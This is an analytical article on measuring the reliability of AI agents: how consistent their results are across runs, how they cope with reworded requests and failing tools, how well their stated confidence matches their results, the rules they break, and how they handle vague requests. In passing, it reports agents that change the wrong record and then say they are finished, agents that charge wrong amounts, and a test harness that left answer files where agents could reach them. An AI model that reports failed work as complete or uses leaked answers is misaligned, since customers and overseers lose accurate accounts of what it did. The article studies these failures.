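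Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested how much the look of the desktop matters. They made two altered desktops by changing the cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, and also changed the wallpaper on one of them. They describe all these changes as cosmetic, although the time zone could conceivably matter in a task that involves dates. They then compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of one run on each of the three desktops.

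| Model | pass^3, same desktop | pass^3, altered desktops included | Net change in tasks always completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | −20 |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | −10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | −1 |

Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Kimi may have been so inconsistent on the normal desktop that the changes made little further difference. Even for Claude, the changes account for only a small part of the problem, because it failed at least once on 38.8 percent of tasks without them.

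Programming agents' scores also vary between runs without sampling randomness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. At temperature 0, the standard deviation of an agent's overall score across benchmark runs was still more than 1.5 percentage points.

Repeated runs also give some evidence about whether an agent failed because it didn't know what to do. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it often carried out that step in another run of the same task. Depending on the model, this happened for 44.4 to 89.2 percent of omitted steps, and the figure was above half for 10 of the 12 models. When a model did carry out the step in another run,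 it was probably not completely ignorant of the procedure, but it may have misjudged the situation in the run that failed.

### How common mixed results are

The number of tasks with mixed results depends on how many times each task is run. An agent that completes a task 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row, so three runs will usually make it look perfectly reliable. Over 50 runs, its chance of succeeding every time is about half a percent. *AeroCopilotBench*, with three runs, found mixed results in 268 of 876 combinations of model and task (30.6 percent). *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which repeated tasks five times, found 24 tasks with at least one success, but only 12 of those were completed every time.

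Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, made many more runs per task. They started with the 278 official τ²-bench tasks and ran Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking ten times on each. They discarded the tasks on which it always succeeded or always failed and kept 200 (39 airline, 85 shop and 76 telecom). They then ran three models 50 times on each of these tasks, for a total of 30,000 attempts.

| Model | Tasks with mixed results, out of 200 |
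|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 123 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 111 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 |

Gill and colleagues kept only tasks that had already produced mixed results for one of the models, so these shares, from 47 to 62 percent, are not estimates for τ²-bench as a whole. But even if every discarded task always gave the same result, between 34 and 44 percent of the original 278 tasks would have mixed results, depending on the model.

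The true shares of tasks with mixed results are probably higher. All 200 tasks gave mixed results when Qwen3-Next attempted them ten times, so it would be strange if 89 of them gave uniform results over 50 runs. The published totals match the number of tasks left after Gill and colleagues kept only those with at least five successes and five failures, or eight of each, depending on how they used the task. A task that the agent completed 48 times out of 50 therefore seems not to count as mixed, despite the two failures. The ten-run screening will also have missed some unreliable tasks, since an agent with a 95 percent success rate has a 60 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

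### How many runs a claim needs

To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent completes a task at least 99 percent of the time, a company needs 299 successful runs without a failure. If the true success rate were exactly 99 percent, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent, and it would be smaller for any lower rate. With 298 runs, the chance is still slightly above 5 percent. If the agent fails once, the company needs 473 runs in total.

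The same calculation shows how little a short perfect record proves.

| Successes without a failure | Lowest success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 299 | 99% |

A claim of 99.9 percent takes 2,995 successes. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the company makes all its runs in one afternoon, they don't show how the agent will perform after the next model update. The company also has to set the number of runs in advance, because stopping whenever the record looks good would make the agent seem more reliable than it is.

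The claim also has to specify which tasks it covers. Running one flight change 299 times supports a claim about that flight change only. If the agent is instead tested once on each of 299 flight changes chosen at random from the airline's real requests, the results support a claim about its average success rate on such requests. They don't show that it is reliable on each one, since it could pass all 299 tests and still always fail on a rare kind of request that the sample missed.

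Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the uncertainty in an average success rate when it is used to predict performance on similar, untested tasks. If testers run M tasks N times each, the variance of the average is v/M + q/(N × M). The variance of the true success rates between tasks is v, and q is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks, where p is a task's true success rate. The value of q measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

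In their simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48 percent of the runs, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. If the testers wrongly treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks, they would get 2.5 points and be far too confident in the average. If they care only about the tasks in the benchmark, the v/M term drops out, and they can make the average as precise as they like by repeating the runs enough times.

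Comparisons between agents need repeated runs too. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a single-run score on SWE-bench Verified could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose. They warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be just noise.

### When a user can catch the mistake

Pass^k is arguably too harsh on an agent whose user can spot a failure and ask it to try again. On a task that takes a minute and has a result the user can easily check, such as making a chart, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time may be only a mild nuisance. It needs 1.25 attempts on average, but its pass^4 of 41 percent makes it look much worse.

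The strength of this objection depends on how many failures the user notices. If the erratic agent gets one retry whenever the user catches a failure, and failed attempts do no lasting damage, then catching every failure raises the chance of ending up with a correct result from 80 to 96 percent, and the chance of four correct results in a row from 41 to 85 percent. If the user catches only half of the failures, the chance of four in a row is 60 percent. The user has to catch about 91 percent of failures for the erratic agent to match the predictable agent's pass^4 of 80 percent.

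Many failures are hard to notice. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. For example, an agent could update the wrong record and report that it had finished, so the customer would have no reason to ask for another attempt.

Software could catch some of these failures. Gill and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an attempt would succeed by comparing the agent's actions and observations with those from known successes and failures on the same task. At one confidence threshold on τ²-bench, the model predicted the outcome of 45 percent of attempts before they had finished, and 84 percent of those predictions were correct. An airline might collect enough such examples for a common request, but not for an unusual one.

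Retries don't make agents fully reliable, even when every failure is detected. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the benchmark's own checker to tell agents whenever an attempt had failed, without saying why, and allowed up to five retries. They repeated this procedure three times per task. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded all three times rose from 45.4 to 55.7 percent for GPT-5, from 61.2 to 66.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7 to 49.6 percent for Kimi K2.5. Depending on the model, agents still failed a third to a half of the tasks at least once.

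Retries also take time. On tasks as long as those in OSWorld 2.0, checking the result and starting again could take more time than the agent saves. Pass@k also depends on each attempt starting afresh. Testers can restore the database after a failed run, but if an agent has given up a customer's seat on a flight that is now full, a second attempt can't get it back.

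## Changed conditions, stated confidence and the severity of errors

Testers who repeat a task usually keep the request and the tools the same, but an airline's customers word the same request in different ways, and its reservation system may time out or return dates in a new format after an update. A wrong booking also does less harm if the agent warns that it may have made a mistake, and more if the customer has paid for it. Rabanser and colleagues measured the effects of changed conditions, agents' stated confidence and the severity of their errors in one study, which they released in February 2026 and revised, with newer models, for the machine-learning conference ICML.

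Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the airline tasks from τ-bench, cut to 26 because the others had faults, and GAIA, which has 165 questions with short, checkable answers that agents have to find by browsing the web, reading files and running code. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and altered data formats. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing a task, and had GPT-4o check the trajectories for broken rules.

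The study's 12 measures fall under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds with probability p, its score on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and 0 when p is one half. A task that it completes 80 percent of the time scores 0.6², or 0.36. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

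Unlike pass^k, outcome consistency can be high for an agent that fails the same tasks every time. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9 percent of questions correctly and the most accurate answered 79.2 percent, but both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs, but some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing every time.

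Estimating an agent's success rate, p, from five runs makes it look more consistent, on average, than it is. An agent that completes a task 80 percent of the time has a 32.8 percent chance of five identical results, which score 1. It has a 41.6 percent chance of a four-to-one split, which scores 0.36, and a 25.6 percent chance of a three-to-two split, which scores 0.04. Its expected score is therefore about 0.49, compared with a true score of 0.36.

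If C is the true score and the runs are independent, the expected score from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K. With five runs, the expected score is therefore a fifth of the way from C to 1. This doesn't change the expected ranking, but it makes agents look closer together. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA is about 0.50 after correction.

The published formula corrects an earlier version. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the original formula gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. The original score was therefore the share of tasks with five identical results. The range of 30 to 75 percent in Rabanser and colleagues' post for general readers comes from that version. Under the corrected formula, agents' averages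 over the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87.

Consistency also covers whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order each time. Suppose that in one run the agent fetches the customer's reservation, searches for direct flights, searches for one-stop flights and changes the booking. In another run it does both searches first, then fetches the reservation and changes the booking. Both runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 for similarity of action types. The score for order is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the number of steps. Here it takes two edits, removing the fetch and inserting it later, so the score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

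On the dashboard, agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for action types and 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions each time but plan their order less consistently. However, the two scales aren't directly comparable. If an agent repeats one search in a five-step run, its order score falls to 0.8 even though it hasn't reordered anything. Many changes of order are also harmless, since it makes no difference which search comes first.

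The last part of consistency is how similar the use of resources, such as money and time, is across runs. The score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If a flight change costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 2 cents, v is 0.2 and the score is 0.82. Costs varied most on GAIA, where the amount of browsing differs from run to run.

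### Rephrased requests, failing tools and new formats

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that normally completes 80 percent of its tasks but only 68 percent after rewording scores 0.85. The table is calculated from the dashboard's scores for the 15 agents, each averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Change | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
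|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tools | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Altered data formats | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but do worse when a task is reworded. The difference is less surprising given how few faults reached the agents. The test software injected a fault into 20 percent of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent. A fault reached the agent only if every retry failed, which happened on about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that made a dozen calls had less than a one in four chance of encountering any fault, whereas rewording affected every task.

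Most of the faults were also easy to recognise, since nine in ten were explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The rest were truncated, garbled or empty responses, which an agent could more easily mistake for genuine results. The high scores show that agents can handle occasional, clearly marked faults, but they are little evidence of how agents would handle a reservation system that fails often or without reporting an error.

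The format changes were mild too. In the airline's data, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and the results came inside an extra layer of structure. On GAIA the question itself could also change, appearing in lower case with "Please" at the start and "Thank you" at the end. For the rewording, which was more extensive, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations, hedges and unfinished sentences. Agents' average score on GAIA was 0.98 for altered formats and 0.82 for reworded questions, so the format changes did almost no harm.

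### What rewording shows about understanding

If an agent handles a request reliably but not a reworded version, that suggests it misunderstood the rewording only if both versions mean the same thing. The study's examples leave some doubt that they do. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and asks about Paris, which solves part of the problem for the agent. In an airline example, written in a style that the main results don't use, a customer with three checked bags becomes one who will have "a few bags" with her, three in total. The rewording drops the detail that the bags are checked, which could change the price on an airline that charges for checked bags. Rabanser and colleagues describe a filter that removes leftover formatting and very short versions, but it wouldn't catch a lost detail.

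On τ-bench, the simulated user, not the agent, reads the reworded scenario. It then writes to the agent in a matching style, so a misreading may be the simulated user's.

Even a rewording that preserves the meaning perfectly can make an agent fail at execution. An agent may understand a casually worded question but type the casual words into a search engine and get worse results. Rabanser and colleagues suggest something similar for GAIA, where a slightly different reading can start the agent on another search strategy and later steps compound the error. The small set of tools in τ-bench's airline tasks leaves less room for this. From the dashboard's figures, the average score for reworded instructions works out to about 0.90 on τ-bench, compared with 0.82 on GAIA.

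A high robustness score doesn't show that an agent understands requests correctly, either. Suppose it always misreads the customer's 50-dollar limit as a limit on the new fare. Rewording the request won't make it fail more often, so it can still score 1 for robustness. When an agent is sensitive to wording, a single test of its understanding is weak evidence. It may identify the goal in a carefully written test question but miss it in the customer's hurried message, so the test should use her words.

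### Whether an agent can tell that it has failed

After a task, the agent reads its own record and rates its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues score these ratings in several ways.

Calibration compares stated confidence with how often the agent is right. As Princeton University's *Methodology* page explains, the testers sort attempts into ten bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each band, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is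 the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose an agent attempts ten flight changes and gets six right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 every time | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 60 every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 90 for the successes, 60 for the failures | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

An agent that rates every booking at 60 is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use those ratings to work out which four to check. The badly calibrated agent in the bottom row is more useful because staff can check everything it rates at 60.

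Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models improved even modestly. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination improved less steadily. It generally rose on τ-bench, but from a low level. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, scored 0.42 according to Princeton University's page on the model, so it tended to report slightly higher confidence when it failed than when it succeeded. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could improve their τ-bench accuracy even modestly by setting aside their low-confidence attempts. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent scored 0.57 for discrimination and the least accurate scored 0.73.

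Misunderstanding may explain some of the misplaced confidence. An agent that takes "costs extra" to mean only the difference in fares will book the 07:10 flight, see the change go through and find nothing wrong in its record. It judges the result by its own reading of the request, so asking it how sure it is can't reveal the error.

The agent rates its confidence only after it has changed the customer's booking, so a low rating can prompt staff to correct the booking but can't prevent the change. The study doesn't test whether agents can predict failure before they act.

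Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score alone, which depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always reports a confidence of 100 gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so its score rises just because it succeeds more often. The most accurate agent on GAIA had a predictability score of 0.80. It would have scored about 0.84 if it had reported a confidence of 79 every time.

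### Wrong charges and other violations

Two agents that both complete 80 percent of their tasks may do very different amounts of harm when they fail. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, one agent puts files in the wrong folder while the other permanently deletes documents. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of attempts that break a rule and the average severity of those attempts. Each of those attempts is rated by its worst violation, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

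Claude 3.5 Haiku broke at least one rule in 33.1 percent of its τ-bench attempts, with an average severity of 0.581. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.331 × 0.581, or 0.81, which looks high given how often it broke rules. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, has a safety score of 0.96 on the same benchmark, according to its *Agent* page from Princeton University. Recent models generally broke far fewer rules.

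Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. This category covers refunding more than the customer paid, applying the wrong discount and charging the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of exact arithmetic, but an agent can also charge the wrong amount because it misses a rule, for example by leaving out the fee for a second bag, or because it misunderstands the request.

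The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but serious ones were not negligible for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose average severity was 0.581. Low and medium violations alone could not average more than 0.5, so at least 16 percent of the model's attempts that broke a rule must have rated high.

The rating scale also makes violations look milder. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10, using instructions that define 6 to 8 as high severity, for errors such as exposing personal data. The formula then counts scores in that range as medium, and it counts errors defined as medium in the instructions as low.

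GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge add to the uncertainty. To notice a wrong refund, it has to calculate the right one, and the agents got this kind of arithmetic wrong. In Dong and colleagues' work, model judges disagreed on about half of the failures they classified, which is another reason for caution. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to add human checks. The judge's errors don't affect the overall reliability score, because that score leaves out safety.

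### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The study's main claim is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Most of that difference comes from consistency, which was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

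The apparent size of the lag depends partly on the scale. The lowest-ranked agent on the dashboard has an accuracy of 16.7 percent and a reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has 74.6 percent and 0.87. Accuracy rises by about 58 points and reliability by only 18. But an agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room for improvement. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the improvement is about 70 percent for accuracy and 58 percent for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less. This comparison uses agents' ranks, not their release dates, so it doesn't show how either measure has changed over time.

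Most agents already scored close to 1 on tests with failing tools and altered formats, so they had little room to improve there. These two parts make up two-ninths of the overall reliability score, but perfect results on both would raise the average agent's overall score by less than 0.01. Harder tests might have revealed progress or new weaknesses.

Equal weighting also affects the reliability scores. Outcome consistency, arguably the measure closest to what most people mean by reliability, makes up only a ninth of the total, while predictability makes up a third. The seventh-ranked agent has a reliability of 0.80 despite an outcome consistency of 0.55. If outcome consistency were the only measure of consistency, its reliability would drop to 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their choices are partly subjective, but they fixed the list of measures before running the experiments so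 that they couldn't pick ones that fitted their hypothesis.

Rabanser and colleagues turned off sampling randomness where they could, but models that reason at length before answering don't offer that setting, so those ran on their makers' defaults. Four of the five models released before 2025 ran without sampling randomness, whereas five of the ten newer ones were reasoning models on default settings. This difference may have hidden progress by making newer models look less consistent, although Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that removing randomness doesn't always help. Reasoning models still came out as more reliable overall.

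The choice of benchmarks and harnesses limits how far the results generalise. GAIA and τ-bench's fictional airline cover a narrow range of work, and the airline's 26 tasks count as much in the average as GAIA's 165 questions. An agent with 80 percent accuracy on τ-bench fails about 26 of its 130 normal attempts, many of them probably on the same few tasks, so there is little evidence of whether it can recognise its failures.

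Each benchmark also had only one harness. While revising the study, the team found that a missing software component had made agents fail every GAIA task involving an Excel file. Agents could also access the correct answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The final version fixes these faults, but they show how easily a harness can make an agent look consistently incapable or better than it is.

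Strong evidence shows that recent agents still give inconsistent results and that, at least on GAIA, their stated confidence often doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that overall reliability improves much more slowly than accuracy is weaker, because that finding depends on how one defines and weights the reliability score.

### If agents become accurate enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. They acknowledge that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but say that current agents are far from 100 percent accuracy.

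On the dashboard, agents with similar accuracy can differ in reliability. Three agents with accuracies between 49.9 and 52.8 percent have reliability scores of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73. But across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and reliability is about 0.92, and on GAIA alone it is about 0.76. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but part of the correlation comes from the Brier score, which rewards accuracy directly.

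For agents that work unsupervised where mistakes are costly, Rabanser and colleagues reject the more moderate objection that users could tolerate unpredictable errors if they were rare, say one in a hundred. They think reliability would stop being a separate concern only at 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They concede that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would then take as much work as going from 90 to 99. Their study didn't test this expectation about future progress.

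The newest models in the final results are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li and colleagues' 20-run tests of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, give some evidence, but only about consistency and on different tasks. Both models still completed some tasks in one run and failed them in another, and their average success rates were far below the accuracy at which Rabanser and colleagues would stop worrying about reliability.

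## How agents handle loose and incomplete requests

Customers rarely word a request as carefully as testers word a task. An underspecified request omits information the agent needs to complete the task as intended, or leaves it ambiguous. The customer who wanted the cheapest Friday flight, for example, didn't say whether a baggage fee counts towards her 50 dollars. To study these requests, researchers take a complete task, remove part of the request or make it vague, and score the agent against the original task. Unlike the rewordings that Rabanser and colleagues tested, which were meant to keep a request's content, these edits take some of it away.

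### Removing part of a request

*AM-Bench* divides the information in a task into the goal, the context and the constraints. The goal is the result the person wants. The context is what the agent needs to know to produce it, such as which file to use, and the constraints limit what the agent may do. Each can be ambiguous (open to several reasonable readings) or missing.

| Task | Complete | Ambiguous | Missing |
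|---|---|---|---|
| Counting lines (goal) | Requests a line count | Requests a suitable summary | Names the file but no output |
| Sales report (context) | Names the authoritative source | Mentions available sources | Gives no source and no way to submit |
| Scheduling (constraint) | Says what is off limits | Bars clearly secret material but presents the profile tools as resources | Doesn't mention any limit |

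The edits also cover the tools' descriptions and results, because an agent could otherwise find the missing fact there.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) automated the editing. A language model splits a request into pieces of information and rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1, first for how critical it is and then for how easily an agent could guess it. A piece's priority is its criticality multiplied by 1 minus its guessability, so an essential piece scores 1 if nobody could guess it and 0 if it is easy to guess. The software then deletes high-priority pieces or replaces them with vague words such as "the file".

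Deleting part of a request can also turn it into a different but clear task. If someone wanted all users aged 18 to 34 and the edit leaves "Find me all users", an agent that lists everybody has completed the new request correctly. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each edited request and discarded the request if every run reached the same result and that result satisfied the new wording. They sorted the rest into requests that agents always failed, requests with varying results, and requests that agents reliably completed anyway.

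The drop in success measures how much a gap in the request hurts, but not whether the agent noticed the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts agents' responses into three kinds: asking the user, stating an assumption and continuing, or continuing with no sign of having noticed. With the Friday flight, the agent could ask whether the limit includes the bag, book the 13:40 and mention that it counted the fee, or book a flight without comment. A stated assumption lets the customer object, but only after the agent has changed her booking.

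### Success with incomplete requests

*AM-Bench* edited 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, with three runs per task and condition, totaling 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the work and kept to the original constraints. Agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them.

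| Request | Work finished | Constraints kept | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
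| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing. Some of those failures were sensible behaviour, because an agent that asked what output the user wanted and then waited counted as not finishing. Of all the kinds of gap, unclear context made agents process the most tokens (pieces of text), about 174,000 per run compared with 107,000 for complete requests, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

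When a constraint was missing, agents finished as much work as before but broke the rule every time they finished. The table's score of zero successes in 2,880 runs is harsh, because the scoring still applied a rule that the request no longer contained. That result suggests that agents had little chance of inferring these rules. Ambiguous constraints are better evidence of misreading, because agents were given part of the rule and still broke it in more than half of their runs.

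The last column estimates how often agents would succeed if their questions were answered. Whenever an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average success on the complete version of the task. Runs without a question kept their original result. By this method, answers would add about 15 points to success for unclear goals, 8 for unclear context and 3 for unclear constraints.

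The formula generously assumes that asking gets the agent everything it lacked, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. But the estimate leaves out any gain from questions the agent should have asked but didn't. Under these assumptions, an agent that asked in every run would recover its full score, so the small gain for constraints mainly reflects how rarely agents asked about them.

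How often an agent asked for clarification depended more on its harness than on its model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna led on complete requests but came fourth and fifth on incomplete ones, with 17.0 and 13.6 percent success, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 24.8 percent. The ranking was the same in the estimates where agents' questions were answered, so stopping to ask doesn't fully explain why the GPT models fell behind.

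### Letting agents ask

Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete requests by deleting pieces of requests from three benchmarks. Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, which saw the complete request, answered questions about the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its own judgement on everything else. The table shows results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that tests agents on a wide range of tools. It gives the share of tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts, counting a task as completed if the model passed at least 75 percent of its checkpoints.

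| Model | Complete request | Incomplete | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The first two columns of scores depend heavily on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each completed at least once, which guarantees those models' perfect scores. They also made sure that half of the incomplete requests were ones that agents had always failed in trials. This ensured a drop to somewhere near 50 percent, so the table doesn't show how much harm users' own omissions do.

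Asking for the missing details recovered only 43 to 67 percent of the loss, depending on the model, even though the simulated user knew every missing fact. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run and still ended 26 points short. A model used to grade the questions most often marked them down for quality, usually because an agent had combined several questions into one.

How often agents asked questions also depended on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 percent of runs on MCP-Atlas but in only 11 percent on SWE-Bench Pro's bug fixes, where permission to ask didn't improve its score. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of its bug-fixing runs, and its score rose from 69 to 91 percent. Perhaps Sonnet expected to find the missing details in the code, as agents often can. On simulated office work, where most agents completed about 30 percent of the tasks with missing details, asking questions raised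 scores by only 4 to 7 points.

Vague wording may be more dangerous than missing details. Pu and colleagues report that phrases such as "an appropriate color" often led agents to confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deleted detail sometimes prompted them to ask. In *AM-Bench*, where nobody answered the agents' questions, agents did worse with missing information than with ambiguous information. But in the benchmark's estimates with answers, they did better with missing goals than with ambiguous ones, by 36.6 to 31.6 percent. This would make sense if agents notice a missing goal more easily than a vague one.

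### Well-sourced answers to the wrong question

A deep research agent searches the web, reads documents and writes a long report with citations. Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out of their requests to these agents. They collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who rewrote each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information that the first lacked. The missing information was usually the scope of the question (such as a period, place or population), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer.

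Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from three sets of research questions and tested three agents. Two of them, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, run on small models trained for this work, and the third was GPT-5.4 with search tools. A model judge scored how well each answer covered what the complete question called for. On one set, ResearchQA, DR Tulu scored 0.791 out of 1 with complete questions, 0.615 without the scope, 0.565 without the precise terms, and 0.294 without any of the removable details. Across agents and question sets, removing all these details cut scores by 26 to 65 percent. Removing only the preferences lowered scores much less, and often not by a statistically significant amount.

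The cited sources supported their claims about as often as before, so a user who checked the references would find nothing wrong. In one example, the question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of the operation was removed, DR Tulu's answer was mostly about coughing up blood, and its score halved.

Not all of this is misreading. A question about a drug's use for bleeding makes sense without the tonsils, and no agent could know that the original question mentioned them. Wen and colleagues checked by hand that each edit removed the right information and read naturally, but a natural question with a broader answer would pass those checks. Their results show how much the missing details matter to the user, but are weaker evidence that a better agent would have noticed they were missing. A few answers even improved. When an edit changed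 "zeolite" to "a mineral adsorbent" and sodium hydroxide to "a base", DR Tulu still discussed both substances and scored higher.

### Noticing a gap without acting on it

Agents sometimes recognise that a request is incomplete but carry on anyway. The table shows how the three research agents responded to DeepResearch Bench questions stripped of all removable details.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
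|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

DR Tulu noticed a gap in the question in about half of its runs and asked about it in one run out of a hundred. On the other two question sets, agents showed no sign of noticing in 73 to 93 percent of runs. The agents' instructions didn't suggest that a question might be incomplete. The public version of DR Tulu also can't hold a multi-turn conversation, so it may behave this way because it was designed to run without a user there to answer.

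In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice any gap in the request. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents notice tend to be the serious ones, which would explain the pattern even if stating assumptions does no harm.

Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025) argue in *COCORELI* that better detection alone can't solve this problem, because nothing in an ordinary agent makes it hold back when it notices a gap. An instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" leaves the decision to the model. In their system, an agent follows a partner's instructions to build structures from parts on a grid, and it can't undo a misplaced part. The software represents each action as a form, which the model fills in from the instructions. While a required field is empty, the software blocks the action and has the model ask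 about that field.

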